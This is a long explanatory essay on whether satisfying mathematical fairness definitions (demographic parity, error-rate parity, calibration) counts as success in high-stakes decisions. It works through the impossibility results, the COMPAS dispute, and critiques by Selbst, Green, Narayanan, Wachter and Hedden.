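# Whether Satisfying a Mathematical Fairness Definition Is a Meaningful Success in High-Stakes Decisions

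## What does it mean for a decision system to satisfy a fairness definition?

Courts, welfare offices, employers and hospitals use statistical models to score people. A model might estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence, how likely a benefits application is to contain an error, or how likely a patient is to need intensive care. Algorithmic fairness is the study, mostly within computer science, of whether such systems treat some groups worse than others. Its standard tool is the fairness metric, a number that an analyst calculates for each group from the system's outputs, and often from the real outcomes too, in order to compare the groups. A fairness definition requires this number to be equal, or nearly equal, in every group, and a system satisfies the definition when it meets that requirement.

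In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) trace mathematical definitions of fairness to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that a test could not satisfy all of them at once. The same conflict arose in 2016 over scores for criminal defendants.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these systems work in two steps. First, a model uses an office's information about a person to produce a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for people it rates as more likely to have the outcome in question. Then someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more people who will have the outcome, but also more who won't. A flagged defendant may be jailed before trial, while a flagged loan applicant gets the loan, because a high score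 in that case predicts repayment.

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to flag applicants whose paperwork contains a serious error. Group A has 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom have made such an error, and Group B has 1,000, 200 of whom have. The base rates, meaning the share of each group that actually has the outcome, are 50% and 20%. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the applicants who made an error, and 70% of the applicants it flags did make one.

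That is enough to fill in everything else. In Group A the tool catches 70% of 500 true cases, which is 350. If those 350 make up 70% of the flags, there must be 500 flags, so 150 of them are false. In Group B it catches 140 true cases out of 200, issues 200 flags and gets 60 of them wrong. Every applicant lands in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Group A | Group B |
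| --- | --- | --- |
| Error, flagged (true positive) | 350 | 140 |
| No error, flagged (false positive) | 150 | 60 |
| Error, not flagged (false negative) | 150 | 60 |
| No error, not flagged (true negative) | 350 | 740 |

Each of the usual rates divides one cell by a total, and most of the disagreement over fairness metrics is about which total to use. The true positive rate is the share of people with an error whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without an error whom the tool flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flags that are right. In this example, the true positive rate and the PPV are both 70% in both groups. The false positive rate is 150 out of 500 in Group A, or 30%, and 60 out of 800 in Group B, or 7.5%, so an applicant whose paperwork has no errors is four times as likely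 to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

### Three families of definitions

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness definitions, most of them variants of three.

Demographic parity requires the system to flag each group at the same rate:

P(flag | Group A) = P(flag | Group B)

The moral idea is that the groups have an equal claim to whatever the system hands out, or an equal claim to be left alone, so each should get its proportionate share. It needs very little data, only the decisions and each person's group, and an auditor can compute it the day the decisions go out. The benefits tool fails it, with flag rates of 50% and 20%. (Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio, 0.4 here, which comes up again as a legal test.)

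Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this definition. First, an employer could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, and still satisfy it by selecting the same percentage of each. Second, a tool that made no mistakes would fail whenever base rates differ. A perfect version of the benefits tool would flag 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. To flag 500 in Group B, the office would have to flag at least 300 people who had done nothing wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the definition suits hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate numbers, but finds it hard to motivate for predicting reoffending.

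Error-rate parity, which Hardt and his co-authors call equalized odds, compares people who have the same real outcome. It has two parts:

P(flag | true case, Group A) = P(flag | true case, Group B)

P(flag | not a true case, Group A) = P(flag | not a true case, Group B)

The moral idea, as Green (2022) puts it in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, is that people who have the same outcome should get similar treatment. Someone with flawless paperwork should not be more likely to be investigated because of how other members of her group filled in theirs. Hardt and colleagues add an argument from incentives. If an organisation has to equalise its error rates, the burden of poor prediction shifts from the group it predicts badly to the organisation, which then has a reason to collect better data. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who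 merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, get it at the same rate in each group.

The data for this definition are harder to get because an auditor needs the decision, the group and the real outcome for everyone, including the people the tool did not flag. An office that investigates only flagged applicants never learns how many errors it missed, so it cannot compute its false negative rate. The benefits tool satisfies half of this definition. It misses 30% of true cases in both groups, but its false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%.

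Calibration starts from the output and asks what it means. A given score should carry the same chance of the outcome in each group:

P(true case | score s, Group A) = P(true case | score s, Group B), for every score s

Many authors also require the chance of being a true case to equal the score itself, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are true cases. In Green's wording, people who are equally likely to exhibit the behaviour should get similar treatment. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds a practical reason for calibration. If a score of 0.3 meant one thing for men and another for women, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. To check calibration, an auditor needs each person's score, group and outcome. Green notes that machine-learning models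 typically satisfy calibration by default, which helps explain its popularity and makes satisfying it less impressive.

For a yes-or-no flag, the matching definition is predictive parity, which authors define differently. Chouldechova requires only that PPV be equal across groups, which an office can check using the outcomes of flagged people alone. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require that unflagged people be equally likely to be true cases in each group. The benefits tool meets Chouldechova's version because its flags are right 70% of the time in both groups. It fails the stricter version because 150 of the 500 unflagged people in Group A are true cases (30%), compared with 60 of 800 in Group B (7.5%).

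Calibrated scores do not guarantee calibrated flags either. Suppose every score above the threshold is either 60% or 90%, and both figures are accurate for both groups. If half of Group A's flags carry the 90% score, 75% of that group's flags will be right. If only one in six of Group B's flags carry it, 65% will be right, so a flag is less reliable for Group B even though the scores are accurate. Benger and Ligett show that this generally happens when an office applies one threshold to everyone, even if each score is the person's true probability. A claim that a system is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to the scores or the flags.

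### Why calibration and error-rate parity conflict

The fourfold gap in false positive rates in the benefits example follows arithmetically from the other numbers, not from a defect in the tool.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN true cases, and the tool correctly flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR), which makes TPR × pN correct flags. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Divide that by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases, and N drops out:

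false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true positive rate

This gives 1 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 30% for Group A and 0.25 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 7.5% for Group B. The only term that differs is p/(1 − p), the odds that a random member of the group is a true case, which is four times as high for Group A.

Chouldechova used this identity to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. If the office equalizes the false positive rates, the groups will differ on another measure instead. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping 70% of its flags correct would mean catching only 17.5% of the true cases in Group A, compared with 70% in Group B. Raising Group B's rate to 30% instead would mean wrongly flagging 240 people there alongside the 140 flagged correctly, so only 37% of the flags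 in Group B would be correct.

The conflict disappears in two cases. The first is when the base rates are equal, because the odds are then equal too. The second is when the tool makes no false flags, because the PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the odds. But if such a tool still missed 30% of true cases, 23% of the unflagged people in Group A and 7% in Group B would be true cases, so it would fail the stricter form of predictive parity. Satisfying that form as well requires perfect prediction.

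Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. Instead of equal error rates, they required the average score of true cases to be the same in each group, and likewise the average score of everyone else. In the benefits example, call these averages y and x. If the scores are calibrated, they add up, within each group, to the number of true cases (100 people who score 0.3 contribute 30 points and 30 true cases). So in Group A, 500x + 500y = 500, and in Group B, 800x + 200y = 200. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of x and y would satisfy them.

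Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two families of definitions when base rates differ. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates but Group A has a higher proportion of true cases, the tool will flag a larger share of Group A, unless it flags true cases and everyone else at the same rate, which is no better than a lottery. If flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be true cases, and the same holds for unflagged people, the system can flag the same share of each group only if the base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general result for scores: when base rates differ, no informative score, short of a perfect one, satisfies any two of the three families.

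### What the result rules out

This result is narrower than its common name, "the impossibility of fairness", suggests. It concerns a single output when groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. Under those conditions, no score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups, both among true cases and among people who are not true cases. Nor can a set of flags that includes both right and wrong ones have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in each group. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the proofs apply equally to a system of human decision makers, so an office cannot avoid the result by replacing the model with caseworkers who judge the same risk.

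An office can still satisfy any one of the three families. It can also have equal PPV and one equal error rate, as the benefits tool does. Reich and Vijaykumar show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that it can have both calibration and error-rate parity if it requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions made by thresholding them. This is a real gain for an office that wants both, but by Chouldechova's identity the flags will then have unequal PPV. Manish Raghavan warns in his survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the scheme works only if the person who receives the score decides strictly by the threshold.

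Research on nearly satisfying several fairness definitions at once is less divided than it can look. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss and colleagues likewise found that the impossibility weakens gradually as the constraints loosen, though they did not try to make their bound tight. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues from a practitioner's perspective that with a small margin of error and a moderate difference in base rates, a large set of models comes close to equality on false positives, false negatives and PPV at once.

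The identity shows why these findings are compatible. If the benefits tool caught 95% of true cases in both groups and 95% of its flags were right, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, a gap many people would accept. If both figures stayed at 70% but the base rates were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 30% and about 24.5%. With the original base rates and a mediocre tool, the three measures can't all be as close to equal. The office could spread the inequality across them, for example with a PPV of 75% in Group A and 65% in Group B and true positive rates of 65% and 75%, but the false positive rates would still be about 22% and 10%. Whether three gaps of ten or twelve points count as "nearly equal" depends on a choice of tolerance that can't be derived from a theorem.

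The theorem also doesn't rank the definitions. Kleinberg and his co-authors say they recommend none of the three, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them is morally required. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a system as fair, because if the recorded data of two groups differ at all, some further criterion will fail, even with equal base rates. But their notion of a criterion covers almost any quantity whose average could differ between the groups, including many that nobody would think of as an injustice.

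### The COMPAS dispute

The modern argument began with COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them in deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters checked whether 7,214 defendants had a new arrest within two years, and counted scores of 5 or more, those above "low", as flags. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones had scored low.

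Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS did well by that standard. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of the flags on Black defendants and 59% of those on white defendants were correct. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

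ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own metric. COMPAS failed ProPublica's test of error-rate parity but roughly passed Northpointe's test of predictive parity. In ProPublica's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest. As Chouldechova pointed out, with base rates that different, a tool that passed Northpointe's test was bound to show some imbalance on ProPublica's. If we put the white base rate into the identity with the PPV and true positive rate that COMPAS achieved for Black defendants, the false positive rate comes out at 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The exact size of the gap ProPublica found was not inevitable, because it also depended on COMPAS catching a smaller share of white reoffenders.

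*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values Northpointe relied on, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Neither side needed to know how COMPAS worked to make its case. Hardt and colleagues call tests of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, group and outcome. With two groups and a yes-or-no flag, those statistics consist of eight counts, the same eight as in the benefits table above. The counts are enough to determine whether the tool satisfies any of the definitions for flags, but they don't show why the office was looking for errors, whether it had recorded them correctly, what happened to the applicants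 it flagged, or whether they could appeal. Chouldechova, whose mathematical identity did much to clarify the dispute, warned in the same paper that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". So when a system for bail, welfare checks, hiring or medical care satisfies one of these definitions, is that a meaningful success, and what has it succeeded at?

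## Why do critics say these definitions judge the wrong thing?

An auditor can check whether the benefits tool satisfies a fairness definition without knowing why the office looks for errors or what it does to the people it flags. Several critics think this is a flaw in the whole approach that better metrics would not fix. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision process, from the policy goal through data, score and human judgement to consequences and appeal, and that a fairness metric measures only one step. The argument has three well-known versions, which rest on different premises.

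### Fairness as a property of institutions

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box, defined by what goes in and what comes out, and to ignore the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness researchers brought this habit, known as abstraction, to a subject it doesn't suit. Their argument runs roughly like this:

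1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice.
2. A model is one component of such a system, and researchers define its fairness by its inputs and outputs alone.
3. The other components, such as judges, employers and legal rules, also affect whether people get fair treatment.

Critics argue that a model can't be fair on its own, and that calling it fair is a category error or, in their term, an "abstraction error".

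"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five ways of making this error, which it calls traps. The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that is meant to be fair. A vendor might promise that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But in most jurisdictions the score is only a recommendation, and judges may depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others, so the promise can hold for the tool's flags but not for the judges' decisions. Suppose a pretrial tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in each group who would not reoffend. Judges release everyone the tool doesn't flag, along with half of the wrongly flagged people in Group B but only a tenth of those in Group A. Among people who would not reoffend, the judges then jail 18% of Group A and 10% of Group B.

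More measurement would help here. For example, an auditor could compare detention rates instead of flag rates. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend including at least one human or institutional element in the system under study.

The formalism trap, which is harder to escape, is the mistake of thinking that a formula can express everything people mean by fairness. Selbst and colleagues say fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. It is procedural because the reason for a decision matters as well as the outcome. An American employer breaks the law by firing someone because of her race, but may be allowed to fire her for another reason. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates and treats an impact ratio below 80% as a warning sign. In court, a low ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job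 and necessary for the business, and the worker can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Software that checks only the ratio leaves out these later steps.

Fairness is contextual because every selection distinguishes between people, and judging which distinctions are wrongful requires knowledge of the particular society. Which errors matter most also depends on context. A false positive in a résumé screen means an extra interview for the employer, whereas a false positive in a bail hearing can keep someone in jail. Fairness is also contestable because legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. Anyone who writes one definition into code takes a side in that dispute, often without any public process.

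The other three traps concern how a tool fits the setting where it is used. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool or a fairness definition to a setting where its assumptions fail. This can happen even between two court districts. The ripple effect trap is to forget that a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Criminal lawyers recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and retribution, but a risk score measures only how likely someone is to offend again, so it may lead judges to put more weight on locking people up to prevent crime. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, add that sentencing policy could shift in this way without formal review or public discussion. The solutionism trap is to start from the technology and so never ask whether to build it.

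The first premise of this argument is less obvious than it looks, because people do call components of a process fair. An exam with clear questions and anonymous marking can be fair even if the university that uses it admits the children of donors first. But a fair exam doesn't make admissions fair, and a vendor who labels a model "fair" invites buyers to think the whole process is fair. Selbst and colleagues don't need the stronger claim that the word has no meaning when applied to a model, and they say outright that avoiding the formalism trap doesn't require rejecting mathematical definitions.

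### Green's perfectly accurate tool

The judges in the example above undid the tool's parity. Green makes a different complaint, which applies even when everyone follows the tool exactly. He distinguishes formal fairness, which means equal treatment at the moment of decision, from substantive fairness, which means reducing the social inequalities that feed into the decision and the harm that follows from it. His argument has these premises:

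1. The standard definitions compare people at a single decision point.
2. In many high-stakes decisions, past and present discrimination has made one group more likely to have the outcome that counts against people.
3. The decision penalises people who have that outcome.

So a decision can satisfy the definitions and still reproduce the inequality, with a new penalty on top.

Green imagines a pretrial tool that makes no mistakes, and so satisfies both calibration and error-rate parity, to show that the problem is not poor prediction. If we take the rates of new arrest in ProPublica's COMPAS data at face value, the tool would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, and judges who jailed everyone it flagged would detain them at those rates. Detention takes away people's freedom, makes a conviction more likely and reduces their chances of employment later. In Green's view,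 using the tool would punish Black communities for having had to live in conditions that lead to crime, while appearing fair.

The perfect tool would still improve on COMPAS. Based on the error rates ProPublica reported, COMPAS flagged about 59% of Black defendants and just over a third of white defendants, so perfect accuracy would cut the gap roughly in half. Green grants that such a tool might help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge would otherwise stereotype as dangerous. His example shows that a gap remains even without any errors, and that neither calibration nor error-rate parity counts this gap as unfair. It doesn't show that accuracy makes things worse.

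Whether the gap is unfair depends on the second and third premises. Northpointe wrote that unequal false positive rates follow naturally when groups "happen to have different distributions of scores". Green replies that discrimination helped to produce the difference, so it is not an accident. Someone could accept this and still think it right to jail dangerous people before trial. On that view, the perfect tool would identify the right people to jail. So Green also has to argue against preventive detention itself, and he cites critics who say it violates human rights and undermines the rights of the accused.

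### Would a different definition help?

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classify fairness metrics by whether a perfect predictor always satisfies them. They call those it always satisfies "bias preserving", because using them means accepting existing social conditions as a neutral baseline. Calibration and error-rate parity are both bias preserving. They call metrics that a perfect predictor can fail "bias transforming". Demographic parity is one of these, since a perfect predictor fails it whenever base rates differ between groups.

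Their example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, when the pandemic forced schools to cancel A-level exams. It adjusted pupils' grades to fit their school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak records got lower marks than they deserved, which disproportionately harmed poorer and ethnic-minority pupils. After a public outcry, the government used teachers' predictions instead. A school's past results no longer limited its pupils' grades, but the change did nothing about why some schools had weaker results. The case is less clear-cut than Green's, because the algorithm was also wrong about many individuals. But even if it had correctly predicted the grade each pupil would have earned, the differences between schools would have remained.

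Wachter and colleagues argue that European non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and that some of the tests courts use for indirect discrimination match demographic parity. They recommend bias-transforming metrics, and say that an organisation that chooses a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the resulting disparity. They acknowledge that their argument assumes existing inequality is a problem, and that a reader who disagrees has no reason to object to preserving it.

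Requiring demographic parity can go wrong too. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton explain why, using a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual injustice and ask what caused it, who is responsible and what would help. Fazelpour and Lipton see most technical work on fairness as small-scale ideal theory. A researcher supposes that groups would be at parity in a just world, treats the measured disparity as the distance from that world, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

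Closing a gap between groups isn't always just. Critics describe an experiment with real data from admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The model had to select men and women at equal rates, which is called demographic parity, without using gender as an input. It relied on clues to gender, such as an applicant's subfield. It favoured applicants in subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The model achieved parity but disadvantaged women in the subfields that had the fewest women. If applicants learned how it worked, women would have a reason to avoid those subfields.

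Demographic parity also ignores the cause of a disparity. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education. Black students are underrepresented relative to white students because of a long history of discrimination, while Asian students do well relative to white students despite discrimination. Demographic parity treats both gaps as the same kind of violation, even though few people would want the same remedy for both.

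Green proposes two remedies, neither of which changes the score. The first, which he calls the relational response, is to reduce the difference between the groups before anyone makes a decision. For bail, that means lowering crime in disadvantaged communities through policies such as improving access to education, welfare and housing, and decriminalising conduct that the state made criminal to subjugate minorities. The second, the structural response, is to make the decision less harmful to the people it goes against. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they saw no rise in reoffending. Courts could also give high-risk defendants material support instead of jailing them.

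An upstream reform that equalised base rates would remove the conflict between calibration and error-rate parity. A downstream reform leaves the conflict in place but reduces the harm from failing either metric. For example, the benefits office might work upstream by simplifying its form so that applicants in Group A make fewer errors, or downstream by helping flagged applicants correct their paperwork instead of investigating them.

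Green still thinks the ordinary methods based on formal definitions are appropriate when the difference between groups doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make one worse. He expects such cases to be rare where the stakes are high.

### COMPAS without the racial disparity

Green's perfect tool still produces a racial gap. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity.

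Several objections would remain even if a risk score satisfied a fairness definition. Jailing people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. A score that defendants can't understand or challenge may deprive them of procedural protection. Incarceration also harms families and neighbourhoods, especially where many people are already in jail. Narayanan argues that these objections need a debate, which a focus on disparity tends to displace, but he doesn't insist that they succeed.

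Critics point to wrongs that don't depend on comparing one group with another. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to everyone regardless of the facts. The judge treats all groups identically but wrongs many people. Green and Hu make the same point about COMPAS, which misclassified many Black and white defendants. They argue that these errors would be concerning even if the rates had been equal. If COMPAS had flagged 45% of the white defendants who had no new arrest, as it did for Black defendants, the two false positive rates would have matched, but just as many Black defendants would have been wrongly flagged.

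Narayanan's argument for calling the fairness of an algorithm a category error takes the form of a dilemma:

1. The question "Is this algorithm fair?" is either about the algorithm's statistics or about the whole decision system.
2. The statistics have only a tenuous bearing on outcomes, harms and justice.
3. The fairness of the whole system depends on the institution, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them.

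We learn little about justice by checking whether an algorithm meets a statistical definition of fairness, and we can't determine whether the system that uses it is fair by examining the algorithm.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Narayanan supports with the record of the past decade. He finds few cases in which people understood an algorithmic harm as discrimination and adequately remedied it on that basis. Among the at least partial successes, he includes Amazon dropping a résumé screener with a gender bias and British police changing a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits the fairness movement with the public pressure behind such changes. In the other cases, he attributes the continuing harm to three causes.

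In some cases, the disparity results from an institution that doesn't work, and fixing it takes a reform movement specific to that institution. In others, people lack explanations, appeals and other ways to contest a decision. An automated system in the Netherlands accused people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Organisations resist these protections because providing them takes human staff, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate. The remaining cases involve political disagreements that scholars can't settle. Amazon said it used cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. People can disagree about how much of a country's racial history a delivery company should have to correct. Narayanan says that one can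 devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer, and that the choice belongs to democratic politics.

This record is good evidence that correcting a disparity often fails to correct the harm, but it is weaker evidence for the second premise as he states it. A statistic can provide accurate and useful information about who gets hurt even when the institution won't act on it or acting on it isn't enough.

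### What the arguments establish

The critics' cases could support any of three conclusions: that satisfying a fairness definition is not sufficient for a fair decision process, that it is not necessary for one, or that it carries no information about whether the process is fair.

The critics establish that satisfying a fairness definition isn't enough to make a decision process fair. A single case in which the tool satisfies the definition and the process is unfair would show this, and they have several, which don't all depend on the same politics. A reader who thinks preventive detention is just won't be persuaded by Green's perfect tool, but will probably still object to judges who override an even-handed score in one group's favour, or to the judge who denies everyone parole.

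Showing that fairness doesn't require satisfying a definition takes an example of a fair process whose tool fails that definition, and none of those cases is one. Green's downstream remedy suggests such an example. Suppose the benefits office uses its flags only to offer applicants help with their forms. An applicant with flawless paperwork is still four times as likely to get an unnecessary phone call if she is in Group A, but that is hard to call an injustice. The impossibility theorem provides a more general argument. Wherever it applies, every tool fails at least one definition, so fairness can't require satisfying all of them unless every such process is unfair. Fairness might still require a particular definition in a particular setting, such as equal false positive rates where a false positive means jail. The critics disagree on whether satisfying a definition is necessary. Green and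 Hu call the statistical account of fairness necessary but not sufficient.

The claim that satisfying a definition carries no information is much stronger. It says that a fair process is no more likely to pass than an unfair one. In terms of probability:

odds of fair after a pass = odds of fair before × P(pass | fair) / P(pass | unfair)

If passing isn't sufficient, P(pass | unfair) is above zero. If it isn't necessary, P(pass | fair) is below one. Neither fact makes the two probabilities equal, and a pass is uninformative only if they are. Suppose that 90% of fair processes and 60% of unfair ones would pass some test, and that an observer starts out thinking the process equally likely to be either. A pass raises the chance that it is fair from 50% to 60%. A failure lowers it to 20%. (The figures are invented, but whenever most processes of both kinds pass, a failure tells the observer more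 than a pass.)

So the third conclusion doesn't follow from the first two, or from the claim that fairness belongs to the whole system. A thermometer reading is evidence about a patient's health, even though only the patient can be healthy or ill. Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can be evidence in the same way when he calls them diagnostics at best, and Fazelpour and Lipton also describe many of them as useful diagnostics.

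Passing a fairness test gives no information on some narrower questions. A perfect predictor satisfies calibration and error-rate parity whether the difference in base rates came from centuries of discrimination or from chance, so passing can't help to distinguish these causes. A pass also loses its value as evidence when an organisation can try several definitions and publish whichever one its tool satisfies, because unfair processes will then pass about as often as fair ones. Fazelpour and Lipton mention a hiring company, pymetrics, that used demographic parity alone to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

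### Deciding under unequal conditions

The most direct reply to the critics is that a judge must decide now whether to release or detain a defendant, and can't wait for better schools and housing. She will rely on something, whether a score or her own impression. Supporters of risk tools often add that the only alternative to a fallible, biased algorithm is a human who has these flaws too.

Green answers that this is a false choice, because a government can also change whom it detains or how it responds to high risk. That is a good answer for a legislature deciding whether to adopt a risk tool, but it helps the judge less. The law has already fixed her options, and she still has reason to want a score that isn't wrong more often about one group than another. Selbst and colleagues recognize a similar constraint on designers. They note that the law sometimes mandates a tool, as Pennsylvania's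 did for sentencing, and advise designers in that position to go ahead while watching for the other traps.

A related reply is that the decision maker may not have the power to make structural reforms. Fazelpour and Lipton partly agree. The decision maker controls only her own predictions, in a situation that many other people created, and they read the impossibility theorems as showing that she can't end every disparity by herself. The metrics don't determine how much of the damage an employer should repair when schools have failed a group of applicants, and the critics have no settled answer either. European law also leaves this largely open. Wachter and colleagues find that courts have spelled out active duties to promote equality in only a few narrow areas.

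Green says his approach offers a range of reforms that each do some good alone, so they don't all have to be achievable at once. Some are within reach of an ordinary office. A benefits office can't change its applicants' schooling, but it may be able to rewrite its form and decide what happens after a flag. Narayanan similarly suggests that employers can recruit more widely among underrepresented groups without changing the algorithm. For larger changes, he thinks advocates have to win over the public. He has heard colleagues object that this takes too long and that marginalised communities have waited long enough. He doesn't judge the objection morally, but he calls it strategically unwise because a fairness measure that the public won't accept will meet fierce resistance.

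Critics also worry that small fixes make large ones less likely. Green asserts that adopting pretrial risk tools legitimises preventive detention and hinders the search for alternatives. If he is right, even an accurate and well-meant fairness test could do harm by making a bad institution look acceptable. Narayanan shares the worry but admits that it is hard to test. He isn't sure whether the push for fairness in areas such as hiring makes matters worse or merely fails to improve them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare places that adopted a "fair" tool with similar places that didn't, and follow both for years to see which went on to deeper reform. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because the places most interested in reform might also be the most likely to adopt the tool. Narayanan shows that vendors of hiring software won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding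 scrutiny of whether their products worked, but this doesn't establish that employers would otherwise have reformed their hiring. So far, an office that wants both equal error rates and a simpler form has little evidence that pursuing one will make the other less likely.

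## Does any of the definitions capture what makes a decision unfair?

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. A company could say this if its algorithm satisfied one of the main definitions. Critics reply that the algorithm is only one part of the decision process. But even considering the algorithm alone, if it wrongly flags 30% of the applicants with correct paperwork in one group and 7.5% in another, does the difference itself wrong anyone? If it does, an algorithm with equal rates has removed an injustice. Unless it does, the judge may have no reason to care that the company has proved the rates equal.

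### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the definitions on a case simple enough to leave little doubt about what is fair. Each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. The people then go at random to room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It uses only the relevant fact, the coin's bias, and not the room, and no other predictor can be expected to do as well.

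Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. Then 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor's results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
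| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictions of heads that are right (PPV) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden collects eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates ten of them, including demographic parity, both halves of error-rate parity and predictive parity. The exception is calibration within groups, which it satisfies because each label gives the coin's true chance of landing heads. It violates the others because room A has clearer cases, with labels further from 0.5, so the predictor makes four mistakes there and eight in room B. The incompatibility result can't explain these violations,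 because it applies only when base rates differ.

If the coin predictor is fair, then fairness doesn't require any of the ten definitions it violates. If it is perfectly fair, then the weaker claim that a violation always counts at least a little against a predictor is also false. Hedden rejects the objection that guesses about coins can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. He argues that we could attach payoffs to the predictions and people would still have no complaint about their room.

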